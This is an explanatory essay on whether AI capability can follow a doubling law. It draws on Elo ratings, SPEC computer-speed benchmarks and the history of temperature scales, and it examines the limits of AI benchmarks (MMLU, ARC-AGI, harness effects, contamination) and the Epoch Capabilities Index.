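Competitive games have a scale on which "twice as strong" has a definite meaning. In the Bradley–Terry model, a player of strength *a* beats a player of strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), leaving draws aside. This is the Rasch formula with the opponent's strength in place of the question's difficulty. The odds of winning are *a*/*b*, so doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent.

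A chess player's Elo rating is a logarithmic measure of this strength, equal to 400 · log₁₀ *a* plus a constant. Because the constant is arbitrary, differences between ratings are meaningful but ratios, such as 2,800 to 1,400, are not. Since 400 · log₁₀ 2 is about 120, a gain of about 120 points doubles the odds of winning. A chess program that gained 120 points every year would follow a true doubling law, because its odds of winning would double every year.

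But this is a ratio of odds, and the odds depend on the contest. Suppose one player has odds of 2 to 1 in a single game. The same player wins a best-of-three match with probability 20/27, or odds of nearly 3 to 1. Neither player has changed, but "twice as good" has become almost three times as good because luck matters less in a longer match. Michell's paradox also applies. The best chess programs now practically never lose to people, so games against people can't show how many times stronger the programs are.

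The odds of winning are a reasonable measure of skill in chess, because being good at chess and winning at chess are nearly the same thing. Most work isn't a contest, though. If one AI model writes a better program than another in 999 cases out of 1,000, its odds are 999 to 1, but each of those programs might be only slightly better. In that case, it would be wrong to call the model a thousand times better at programming.

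### Why computer speed could double

Proponents' best precedent from chips is computer speed, not the component count. Speed depends on context, much as intelligence does, but it still had a doubling trend.

The textbook chapter *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026) treats the time a computer takes to run real programs as the only consistent and reliable measure of its performance. If computer Y takes *n* times as long as computer X to run a program, X is exactly *n* times as fast on that program, but not necessarily on others. The chapter compares two server processors, one from Intel and one from AMD, on ten programs. On a simulation of a computer network, Intel's took 138 seconds and AMD's took 199, so Intel's was 1.44 times as fast. On a program that translates code for the machine to run, Intel's took 371 seconds and AMD's took 310, so which processor is faster depends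 on the program.

Engineers dealt with this by agreeing on standard sets of programs. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit organisation founded in 1988, publishes the best-known ones. As SPEC (2024) explains, testers time each program and divide the time on a fixed reference machine by the time on the computer under test. The reference machine took 1,775 seconds to run one program, so a computer that ran it in about 354 seconds scored 5.0 on it. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios, which is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* ratios. If a new computer is 2, 4 and 8 times as fast as an old one on three programs, its overall score is 4 times the old one's, because 4 is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8.

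An ordinary average would have given 4.67, but its result can depend on which machine is the reference. Suppose computer A takes 10 seconds on one program and 40 on another, while computer B takes 20 on both. With A as the reference, B's ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so B looks 25% faster. With B as the reference, A's ratios are 2 and 0.5, so A looks 25% faster. The geometric mean is 1 both times. Changing the reference machine doesn't affect how two computers compare under SPEC's method, but changing the reference computer in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence can reverse the ranking.

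The choice of programs still matters. Suppose the speed-ups of 2, 4 and 8 took four years, and compare that basket with two others:

| Speed-ups in the basket | Overall speed-up | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8 | 4.0 | 2 years |
| 4, 8, 8 | 6.3 | 1.5 years |
| 2, 2, 4 | 2.5 | 3 years |

So the rate depends on the basket, but there can be a doubling time whichever programs one picks. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so if the speed of every program follows a straight line on a logarithmic axis, their geometric mean does too. This is much better than using ordinal scores, which don't determine even the shape of the curve.

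Real computers came close to this for a long time. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* reports that performance on SPEC's integer programs, which mostly work with whole numbers and text, grew by about 52% a year from 1986 to 2003. At that rate, performance doubled about every 1.7 years and rose more than a thousandfold in all. Growth then slowed to 23% a year until 2011, under 12% until 2015, and 9% since. At 9% a year, performance doubles every eight years.

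Others read the record differently. Ekman, Warg and Nilsson (2004), in *An In-Depth Look at Computer Performance Growth*, found that performance grew by more than 50% a year only until 1996, and by 41% a year from then to 2004. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) estimates that mainstream processors became 28 times as fast over nearly the same years, or about 52% a year, though its author drew the trend line by eye. It also estimates that floating-point performance, which scientific simulations need, grew by 64% a year before 2004, while the textbook puts that rate only one or two percentage points above the integer rate. These disagreements are large for one of the most carefully measured trends in technology, but nobody in this dispute doubts that growth was roughly exponential for many years and then slowed sharply.

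After about 2004, the number of components on a chip kept doubling, in line with Moore's law, but the speed of ordinary programs fell behind. Until then, smaller transistors had run faster without making the chip hotter. When that stopped, manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, which only helps with work that can be split up. If a tenth of a job has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make the whole job more than ten times as fast.

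SPEC's trend line also had some of the weaknesses that critics find in AI benchmarks. Its set of test programs changed repeatedly, and only six programs appeared in at least three of the first six versions. SPEC retired the sixth version, from 2017, on 17 November 2026 and replaced it with a new one. SPEC warns that scores from one version generally can't be converted to another, so anyone who draws a long trend has to link versions through computers tested on both. The scores also depend partly on software. Microprocessor Report (1995) estimated that better compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, were adding 5–10% a year to the growth from new processors.

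Testers could also use compilers to cheat. In a note on one result, SPEC (2022) ruled that the tester's compiler had sped up a benchmark by using advance knowledge of its code and data, in a way that had little use elsewhere. According to TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*, the compiler was Intel's and the ruling covered more than 2,600 results. Using a suite of many programs limits the effect of such cheating. In a suite of ten, making one program twice as fast raises the overall score by only 7%.

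Computer speed could support a doubling trend despite all this for two reasons. Every component was a time, which is a ratio quantity without any statistical treatment. And most of the components improved together, since a faster chip speeds up nearly everything. In the textbook's comparison, both server processors beat the reference machine, whose chip dates from 2006, on all ten programs, by factors of about 5 to 24. The sceptics' first premise is therefore slightly too strong. A doubling law can rest on separate quantities rather than a single underlying speed, as long as "twice as much" has a meaning for each of them and they grow more or less in step.

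Most AI benchmarks don't meet this condition, because their components are shares of correct answers. Every computer in SPEC's tables finished every program with the right output, so they differed only in how long they took. AI models often fail a task outright, and a single score of zero makes a geometric mean zero. A share of correct answers also can't double once it has passed 50%. To copy SPEC's method, a proponent would have to combine measures such as time, cost or task length.

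Even if the performance of machine intelligence followed a doubling law, its usefulness might not double at the same rate. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives the example of weather forecasting, where a computer that needs 24 hours to predict tomorrow's weather is useless, but one that needs 12 is valuable. Doubling the speed again would add much less value.

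### The precedent of temperature

A more ambitious hope is that intelligence will eventually get a proper scale of its own, as temperature did. Temperature measurement in the eighteenth century may have resembled the measurement of AI today. Chang (2007), in *Inventing temperature*, explains how scientists judged whether their thermometers were reliable without relying on the thermometers themselves. The Roots of Progress' review of the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, describes the first obstacle. Marking a scale requires something that is always equally hot, which is hard to check without a thermometer.

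Thermometers with different liquids also disagreed between their fixed points, because mercury and alcohol don't expand in quite the same way. Nobody could find out which liquid expanded evenly without already knowing the true temperature. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault got around this by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed, while air thermometers agreed much better.

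This still gave no meaning to "twice as hot". That came from the theory of heat engines, in the work of William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. An ideal engine takes in heat *Q*₁ at a high temperature *T*₁ and gives off heat *Q*₂ at a lower temperature *T*₂. Thomson defined temperature so that

*T*₁/*T*₂ = *Q*₁/*Q*₂

One body is twice as hot as another if an ideal engine running between them takes twice as much heat from the first as it gives to the second. This definition doesn't depend on mercury, alcohol or any other substance, so physicists could use it to determine which thermometers were wrong and by how much.

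In some ways AI is easier to study than people. A model doesn't get tired, and a researcher can reset it, give it the same test a thousand times, or remove parts of it to see what changes. Such experiments ought to help researchers find regular laws, if there are any.

I still find the parallel doubtful. Early thermometers could be checked against touch, because people could mostly agree about which of two things was much hotter, whereas informed people look at the same few years of AI and disagree about whether progress was fast or slow. The thermometers also differed by small amounts, while AI measures differ in the shape of their curves, with one rising in a straight line over the same years in which another rises exponentially. And AI has no fixed point like the freezing of water, which any laboratory can reproduce. Benchmark designers choose tasks that separate the current models, so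 the fixed points change as the models improve.

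## What benchmark scores can and cannot show

The sceptics' third premise is that benchmarks measure narrow tasks, so their scores cannot stand in for intelligence. The clearest example in its favour is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) gives an Elo rating of 3,144 for the version that beat the European champion in October 2015, and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, published two years later. About 120 Elo points double the odds of winning, so the odds doubled about 17 times, or once every six weeks or so. Over those two years the program gained no ability at anything except Go. When DeepMind later applied the same method to chess, the new program had to learn the game from scratch.

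Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, so it depends on the claim as much as on the test. AlphaGo's rating measures strength at Go very well but does not measure intelligence. This caused no confusion because people knew the rating was about Go. Confusion is much more likely with benchmarks that have "reasoning" or "understanding" in their names.

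### Benchmarks with general names

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticised this practice in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, before chatbots were common. The title comes from a Sesame Street book about a museum that claims to contain everything. They discuss ImageNet and GLUE, two benchmarks that researchers treated as general. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that one of its creators called an attempt to map "the entire world of objects". GLUE is a set of English-language tasks whose full name includes "General Language Understanding". Raji and colleagues accept that such benchmarks are useful, but they object that designers built them from whatever was easily available, not from any theory of vision or language, and that people then read the scores as progress towards general ability.

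A limited set of questions can measure a broad ability if the questions are a representative sample. A poll of a thousand voters can represent millions because the pollster knows who the voters are and can pick them at random. A benchmark designer could sample primary-school arithmetic problems in a similar way, but there is no list of language-understanding tasks to sample from.

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. About 78% of these papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

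The review covers academic papers and misses many benchmarks that companies release. Agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper was only moderate. The review also measures how carefully designers justify their benchmarks rather than how wrong the scores are, and a poorly justified benchmark may still work well.

### Floors and ceilings

A percentage score has a floor and a ceiling, and both distort rates of growth. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from astronomy to international law. When the test came out in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and the older GPT-2 scored 32.4%, while random guessing would score 25%. GPT-3's score was about 1.35 times GPT-2's. But if each model knew some of the answers and guessed the rest at random, GPT-2 would have known about 10% of the answers and GPT-3 about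 25%, or about 2.5 times as many.

Near the ceiling, a gain of five points can be larger or smaller than the same gain lower down, depending on whether we measure errors or correct answers. A rise from 90% to 95% halves the errors, while a rise from 45% to 50% removes only about a tenth of them. But the rise from 45% to 50% increases correct answers by 11%, compared with less than 6% for the rise from 90% to 95%.

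The true ceiling may also be below 100%. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so Lee puts the highest honest score at around 93%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, which shrank the remaining gap by 28% if the ceiling is 100%, but by 58% if it is 93%.

Since 2024, all frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU, and Lee notes that such small differences could be noise. A chart of MMLU scores would now show progress halting, but only because the test is saturated, meaning that the models get few of its questions wrong.

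### Leaks, tuning and easy grading

A score can also rise because the model has seen the questions before, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a kind of problem, and its training data included a fifth of the test with the answers. If it remembers those answers and solves 60% of the rest, it will score 68%. Bean and colleagues point to GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school word problems. Models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests contamination has inflated the original scores.

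Benchmarks can become contaminated without anyone cheating, because their questions end up on the web and developers train on the web. Bean and colleagues add that when many researchers compete on one benchmark for years, the methods that survive are those that suit it. This tuning can happen even if nobody has seen the test questions.

The choice of tasks is another problem. Designers have to grade thousands of answers cheaply, so they prefer tasks with a single correct answer. In the review, 81% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, which gives credit only if the model's answer is identical to the stored one. Lee points out that work in a real job is often connected to other tasks and people, that its goals may change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good.

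The use of easily graded tasks in benchmarks matters more for a trend than for a single comparison. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so tasks that are easy to grade are also easy to train on. We should therefore expect AI to improve faster on benchmarks than on work that is hard to grade, even if no test questions leak into the training data.

### Sudden jumps and smooth curves

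The scoring rule can change the shape of a trend even when the models stay the same. Around 2022, researchers reported "emergent" abilities, which small models seemed to lack and larger ones suddenly had. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the metric. They tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on arithmetic. When only a fully correct answer counted, scores stayed low and then rose sharply as the models got larger. When the researchers instead counted how many tokens of the answer were wrong, the same models improved smoothly with size.

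The arithmetic behind this is simple. If a model gets each step of a calculation right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten steps right with probability *p*¹⁰. Suppose *p* rises by ten percentage points a year:

| Year | Accuracy per step | Ten-step answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
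| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |

Accuracy per step rises linearly, while the share of correct answers more than triples every year. Someone who saw only the last column could easily conclude that progress follows a doubling law. With twenty steps instead of ten, the share would grow even faster, rising more than tenfold in the final year instead of about threefold.

Both columns are correct. If a bridge design needs ten correct calculations, nine are not enough, so the jump in complete answers matters to the person using the model. But it isn't evidence that the model itself changed suddenly. The example is simplified, because a model that notices and corrects its own mistakes will do better than *p*¹⁰.

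### ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmark, published in 2019 with *On the Measure of Intelligence*, so that narrow skill would not be enough to score well. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, and the tasks require only knowledge that a young child has, such as how to count or recognise objects. The questions used for official scores are not public.

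The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recounts the history of the ARC-AGI benchmark. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the tasks, and the 2024 winner solved 53.5%. OpenAI's o3, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, then made a breakthrough. In March 2025 the foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, with tasks that take people about five minutes instead of thirty seconds. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small puzzle games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

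Claims that AI fails these tests are out of date. The table combines the history with later results from ARC Prize and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Version | Early result | Best result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20%, 2020 competition | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24%, 2025 competition | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.5%, best model at release | 81.2% or 100%, depending on the set-up |

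The first two versions of ARC-AGI no longer separate the best models. Ten entries in ARC Prize's table, from June to November 2026, all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6.2 leads Claude Fable 5.2 by two percentage points, which is two or three tasks in a set of 120. In December 2026 an entry by Yi-Chia Chen that ran without internet access won the competition's grand prize with 91.25% on the secret ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

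Keeping the test tasks secret did not fully protect the benchmark. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colours when reasoning about grids of numbers, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. The paper concludes that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. Developers can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful ones. The secret tasks then resemble puzzles the model has trained on, even if it has never seen those exact tasks. Chollet and colleagues think this has helped models, but can't say by how much.

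Small specialised models are further evidence that a high score doesn't require general ability. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Gemini 3 Pro, which can also write essays and computer programs, scored 31% on the same benchmark in late 2025, though on a different set of tasks. Like AlphaGo's rating, the small model's score is real but isn't evidence of ability in other areas.

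### The model and its set-up

A score on ARC-AGI-3 also depends on the harness, the software that presents the task to the model and keeps a record of what has happened. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead, the same model scored 38.3%.

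OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but the benchmark's owner, ARC Prize, later found a similar gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning. Many reports compared the 99.9% with an earlier model's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, so they mixed an improvement in the model with a change in the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made the same comparison.

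A harness can also contain the skill being tested. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness whose makers had studied some of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation therefore keeps results from specially built harnesses off its official leaderboard.

Even with a fixed harness, the scoring rule for ARC-AGI-3 can turn steady progress into a jump. For each completed level, the score is

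*S* = (*h*/*a*)²

where *h* is the number of moves a fairly good human player needed and *a* is the number the model needed, with a cap for models that beat the human. When the benchmark came out, the foundation also stopped a model once it had used five times the human number. Suppose the human needs 20 moves, and four successive models need 200, 100, 50 and 25. The number of moves halves each time, but the scores are 0%, 4%, 16% and 64%. One more halving reaches the cap. Here the number of moves follows a halving law, and the score hides it.

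The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of ten testers completed each game. But OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A model that scores near 100% therefore plays these games much better than the typical person. ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels.

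### Why narrow tests are still useful

Even a narrow test usually puts models in the right order when the gap between their scores is large. With the standard harness, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 81.2% in November, and the later model is almost certainly better at learning unfamiliar games. Small gaps are less reliable. With the same harness, Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%, but in ARC Prize's main table, Astra is ahead by 100% to 97.7%.

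A narrow test can sometimes detect a broad change too. Models that were only pretrained did badly on ARC-AGI-1 whatever their size, and the first reasoning models did much better. *ARC-AGI-3* credits ARC-AGI-1 with detecting an advance that soon made AI useful for programming. The benchmark's designers have an interest in this claim, but the sequence of events supports it. Faisal reports that they also link ARC-AGI-3 to the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, which they think drew on the same abilities to plan, remember and explore.

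Newer tests are also broader and harder. On Humanity's Last Exam, a successor to MMLU, the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. A model that did well on dozens of such tests would be much harder to dismiss as a narrow system like AlphaGo.

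Combining tests helps with faults that differ from one test to another, such as a leak of one set of questions, but not with faults they share. If nearly all benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can grade, their average will too. So the third premise is too strong if it means that scores are no evidence of broad ability. But it is a sound objection to inferring a doubling time from scores, because their rate of growth depends on the guessing floor, the ceiling, the harness and the scoring rule.

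### The rising cost of harder tests

Benchmarks can also show what AI cannot yet do, but only if a model fails some of the tasks because they are too hard for it. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 did not meet this condition, since changing the settings nearly tripled it. Finding tasks that are too hard for current models is becoming expensive.

Part of the expense is human labour. METR, an organisation that measures how long a software task AI can complete, pays programmers at least $50 an hour to do the same tasks for comparison. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, assuming METR could find someone willing to take weeks away from their job. At that rate, fifty such tasks with two people on each would cost $800,000. The cost is proportional to the length of the task, so if the tasks AI can complete keep doubling in length, the cost of each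 human comparison will keep doubling too.

Running the tests is expensive too. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 to test GPT-6 Astra once with the standard harness at its highest reasoning setting. To make ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up its own game studio, built 135 games and had ten people try each one. AI took about five years to make much headway on ARC-AGI-1, but less than six months after ARC-AGI-3 was released, a model scored 99.9% on it with the more generous harness.

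The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Counting the moves in a game is easy, but judging whether an idea is new and good may take an expert far longer than the model took to produce it.

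## Whether one general factor underlies AI test results

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, even though each benchmark may be narrow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Results on benchmarks from different categories correlated almost as strongly (median 0.68) as results on benchmarks from the same category (median 0.79). This is the best reply to the claim that intelligence is only a bundle of skills, because one number can summarise correlated skills with little loss of information.

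### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in schoolchildren. Those who did well in one subject tended to do well in the rest, which he explained with a general factor, *g*, that helps with every kind of mental work. Factor analysis, which grew out of this idea, looks for a few dimensions that can account for a large table of test scores. AI researchers often use a closely related method, principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between test takers as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

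Suppose ten tests have the same spread of scores. If the tests are uncorrelated, no weighted sum of the scores can capture more than 10% of the variation. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the best sum captures 55%, and if all ten are perfectly correlated, it captures 100%. In typical sets of human mental tests, the general factor, *g*, accounts for somewhat less than half of the variation.

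Test scores can show a general factor even if the mind has no single general ability. Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, showed in 1916 that the same correlations appear if people have many small, independent abilities and each test draws on a large random selection of them. Any two tests then correlate because their selections overlap. Psychologists still disagree about what *g* is, although hardly anyone disputes the correlations.

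### General factors in AI models

Researchers began looking for a general factor once there were enough language models to compare. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found a single factor that accounted for 85% of the variation. But many of the 1,232 were retrained versions of the same few models, so there were far fewer than 1,232 independent cases. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and needed three factors, which it identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used about 100 public models and found that one component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation on standard benchmarks.

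Part of this agreement between tests comes from comparing old models with new ones. Here are four imaginary models:

| Model | Year | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2026 | 80 | 90 |
| D | 2026 | 90 | 80 |

In each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at writing. Across all four models, the correlation between the two scores is still 0.95 because both skills improved between 2023 and 2026. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks spanning long periods with few data points show higher correlations for this reason. The warning matters most for someone choosing between two current models. A doubling law is about models released years apart, and a single number describes most of the change over that time.

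Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with scores on at least eight of them. One component captured about half the variation, and every benchmark that contributed much to it had a positive weight of similar size. Many models had no scores on some benchmarks, so the researcher estimated the missing scores from similar results, which may make the data look more consistent than they are. That share is well below the figures from 2023 and 2024, but the tests and models differ too much to conclude that the general factor has weakened.

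Only one other component stood out from what random data would produce, and only barely. Tests in which a model operates a computer or does simulated office work had positive weights on it, while tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics had negative weights. The researcher named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

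Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability affects how well models do at unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want a model that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. The heavy spending on training data for particular industries also suggests a contingent world, though developers might spend this money even if training on one industry helped a great deal with others.

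A doubling law could hold even if AI abilities improve together only because developers pay to improve each one. It held for computer speed, which was really many separate speeds that improved together. But the AI trend would then depend on that spending, and a skill that no developer pays for may improve more slowly.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI turns the common factor into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they developed with funding from Google DeepMind and together with some of its researchers. It is similar to item response theory, but each benchmark's average score takes the place of answers to individual questions. The formula is

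score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the capability of the model, *D* the difficulty of the benchmark and *α* its steepness. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. It gives 50% when *x* is 0, 73% when *x* is 1 and 88% when *x* is 2. When *x* is −1 it gives 27%.

On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, a model that scores 88% has a capability 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 27% has a capability 1 unit below it, so the two models are 3 units apart. On a benchmark with a steepness of 2, the same scores would put them only 1.5 units apart, because a given difference in capability changes the score more.

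The method can also compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a steepness of 1. On the easier one, an old model scores 27% and a middling model scores 50%, which puts the middling model 1 unit ahead. On the harder one, the middling model scores 27% and a new model scores 73%, which puts the new model another 2 units ahead, or 3 units above the old one. The index can therefore cover many years even though each benchmark saturates quickly.

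Nobody knows the difficulties and steepnesses in advance, so a computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The public version has used 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do, but they tried one because it was the simplest option. Their formula works fairly well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It is less accurate where developers have specialised. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on a programming benchmark, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on a benchmark that uses images.

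### Why the index cannot double

The formula uses only the difference between *C* and *D*, so adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The scale's zero is therefore arbitrary. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every steepness leaves the scores unchanged too. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old language benchmark, which gave GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI chose to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, which puts GPT-4 at about 126. GPT-5's capability is 1.66 times GPT-4's on the paper's scale and 1.19 times on the public one, but these ratios are meaningless because they depend on where the zero is set.

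At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the best score would take about eleven years to double from 150 to 300. If Epoch AI had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 0 and GPT-5's at 20, doubling GPT-5's score would take about 17 months at the same rate. On either scale, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before, because the index rises in a straight line.

The odds of answering a benchmark question correctly could follow a doubling law, but the doubling time would depend on the benchmark. With a steepness of 1, the index's formula is the Rasch model on a logarithmic scale, with e^*C* as the ability, and equal steps in *C* multiply the odds of success by equal amounts. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain 0.55 units a year, which would double the odds about every 15 months on a benchmark with a steepness of 1 and every 5 months on one with a steepness of 3. Because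 real benchmarks differ in steepness, the index gives doubling times for individual benchmarks but none for capability in general. Even if all benchmarks were equally steep, only the odds of getting a benchmark question right would be doubling.

Progress that follows a straight line on the capability scale can follow an exponential curve on another measure. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has an even chance of completing. They fitted a formula relating the two on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that relationship still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means the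 time horizon doubles about every four months.

The index is also consistent with Altman's formula, in which intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources. Ho and colleagues found that, within three families of Meta's Llama models, ten times the training compute added about 0.4 units to a model's score on average, or roughly eight months of progress at the frontier. The estimate is rough because each family had only four models.

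### The trend and the 2024 acceleration

The table shows some of the models that set records on the index, with their scores in the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

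GPT-6 Astra then took the lead with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. As the title suggests, the order depended on the subject. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index but only 164 on the software version, where Fable 5.1 had 167. By November 2026 their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index, as Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

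Using models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the speed-up is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times. In its September 2026 estimate, Epoch AI instead fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, and found a rise of 14 points a year for the reasoning models and 6 for the others. Extending the reasoning line gives about 168 points for mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 fits that trend.

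The earlier analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, with a 90% interval that ended in August, but OpenAI didn't release the first reasoning models until September. This seems to conflict with the idea that reasoning models caused the acceleration, but the method probably explains the mismatch. The earlier analysis required the two parts of the line to meet. The later analysis allows a jump, and on the day the first reasoning models appeared, the reasoning line was already almost 5 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. Extended backwards, the two lines cross around February 2024, so a method that can't represent a jump would date the acceleration too early.

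Steady progress can also easily look like an acceleration. Ho and colleagues generated artificial data in which capabilities grew at a constant rate, and their test still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. On the real data, they estimated that progress had become 1.95 times as fast, just short of the twofold speed-up they required for a detection. They recommend using the test only to flag possible accelerations for further study.

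Even a real acceleration would not make the index exponential. Because the index's zero is arbitrary, a proponent could claim at most that the yearly gains keep doubling. The gains roughly doubled once, around 2024, and the index has since fit a straight line.

### Does the index have the right spacing?

Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This is also what someone has to assume to say that progress sped up in 2024. Critics reply that the equal spacing comes from the curve in the formula. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 90% and 99% on a benchmark with a steepness of 1. The logistic curve and the normal curve, another S-shaped curve that statisticians often use, turn these scores into different gains:

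| Curve | Gain from 50% to 90% | Gain from 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
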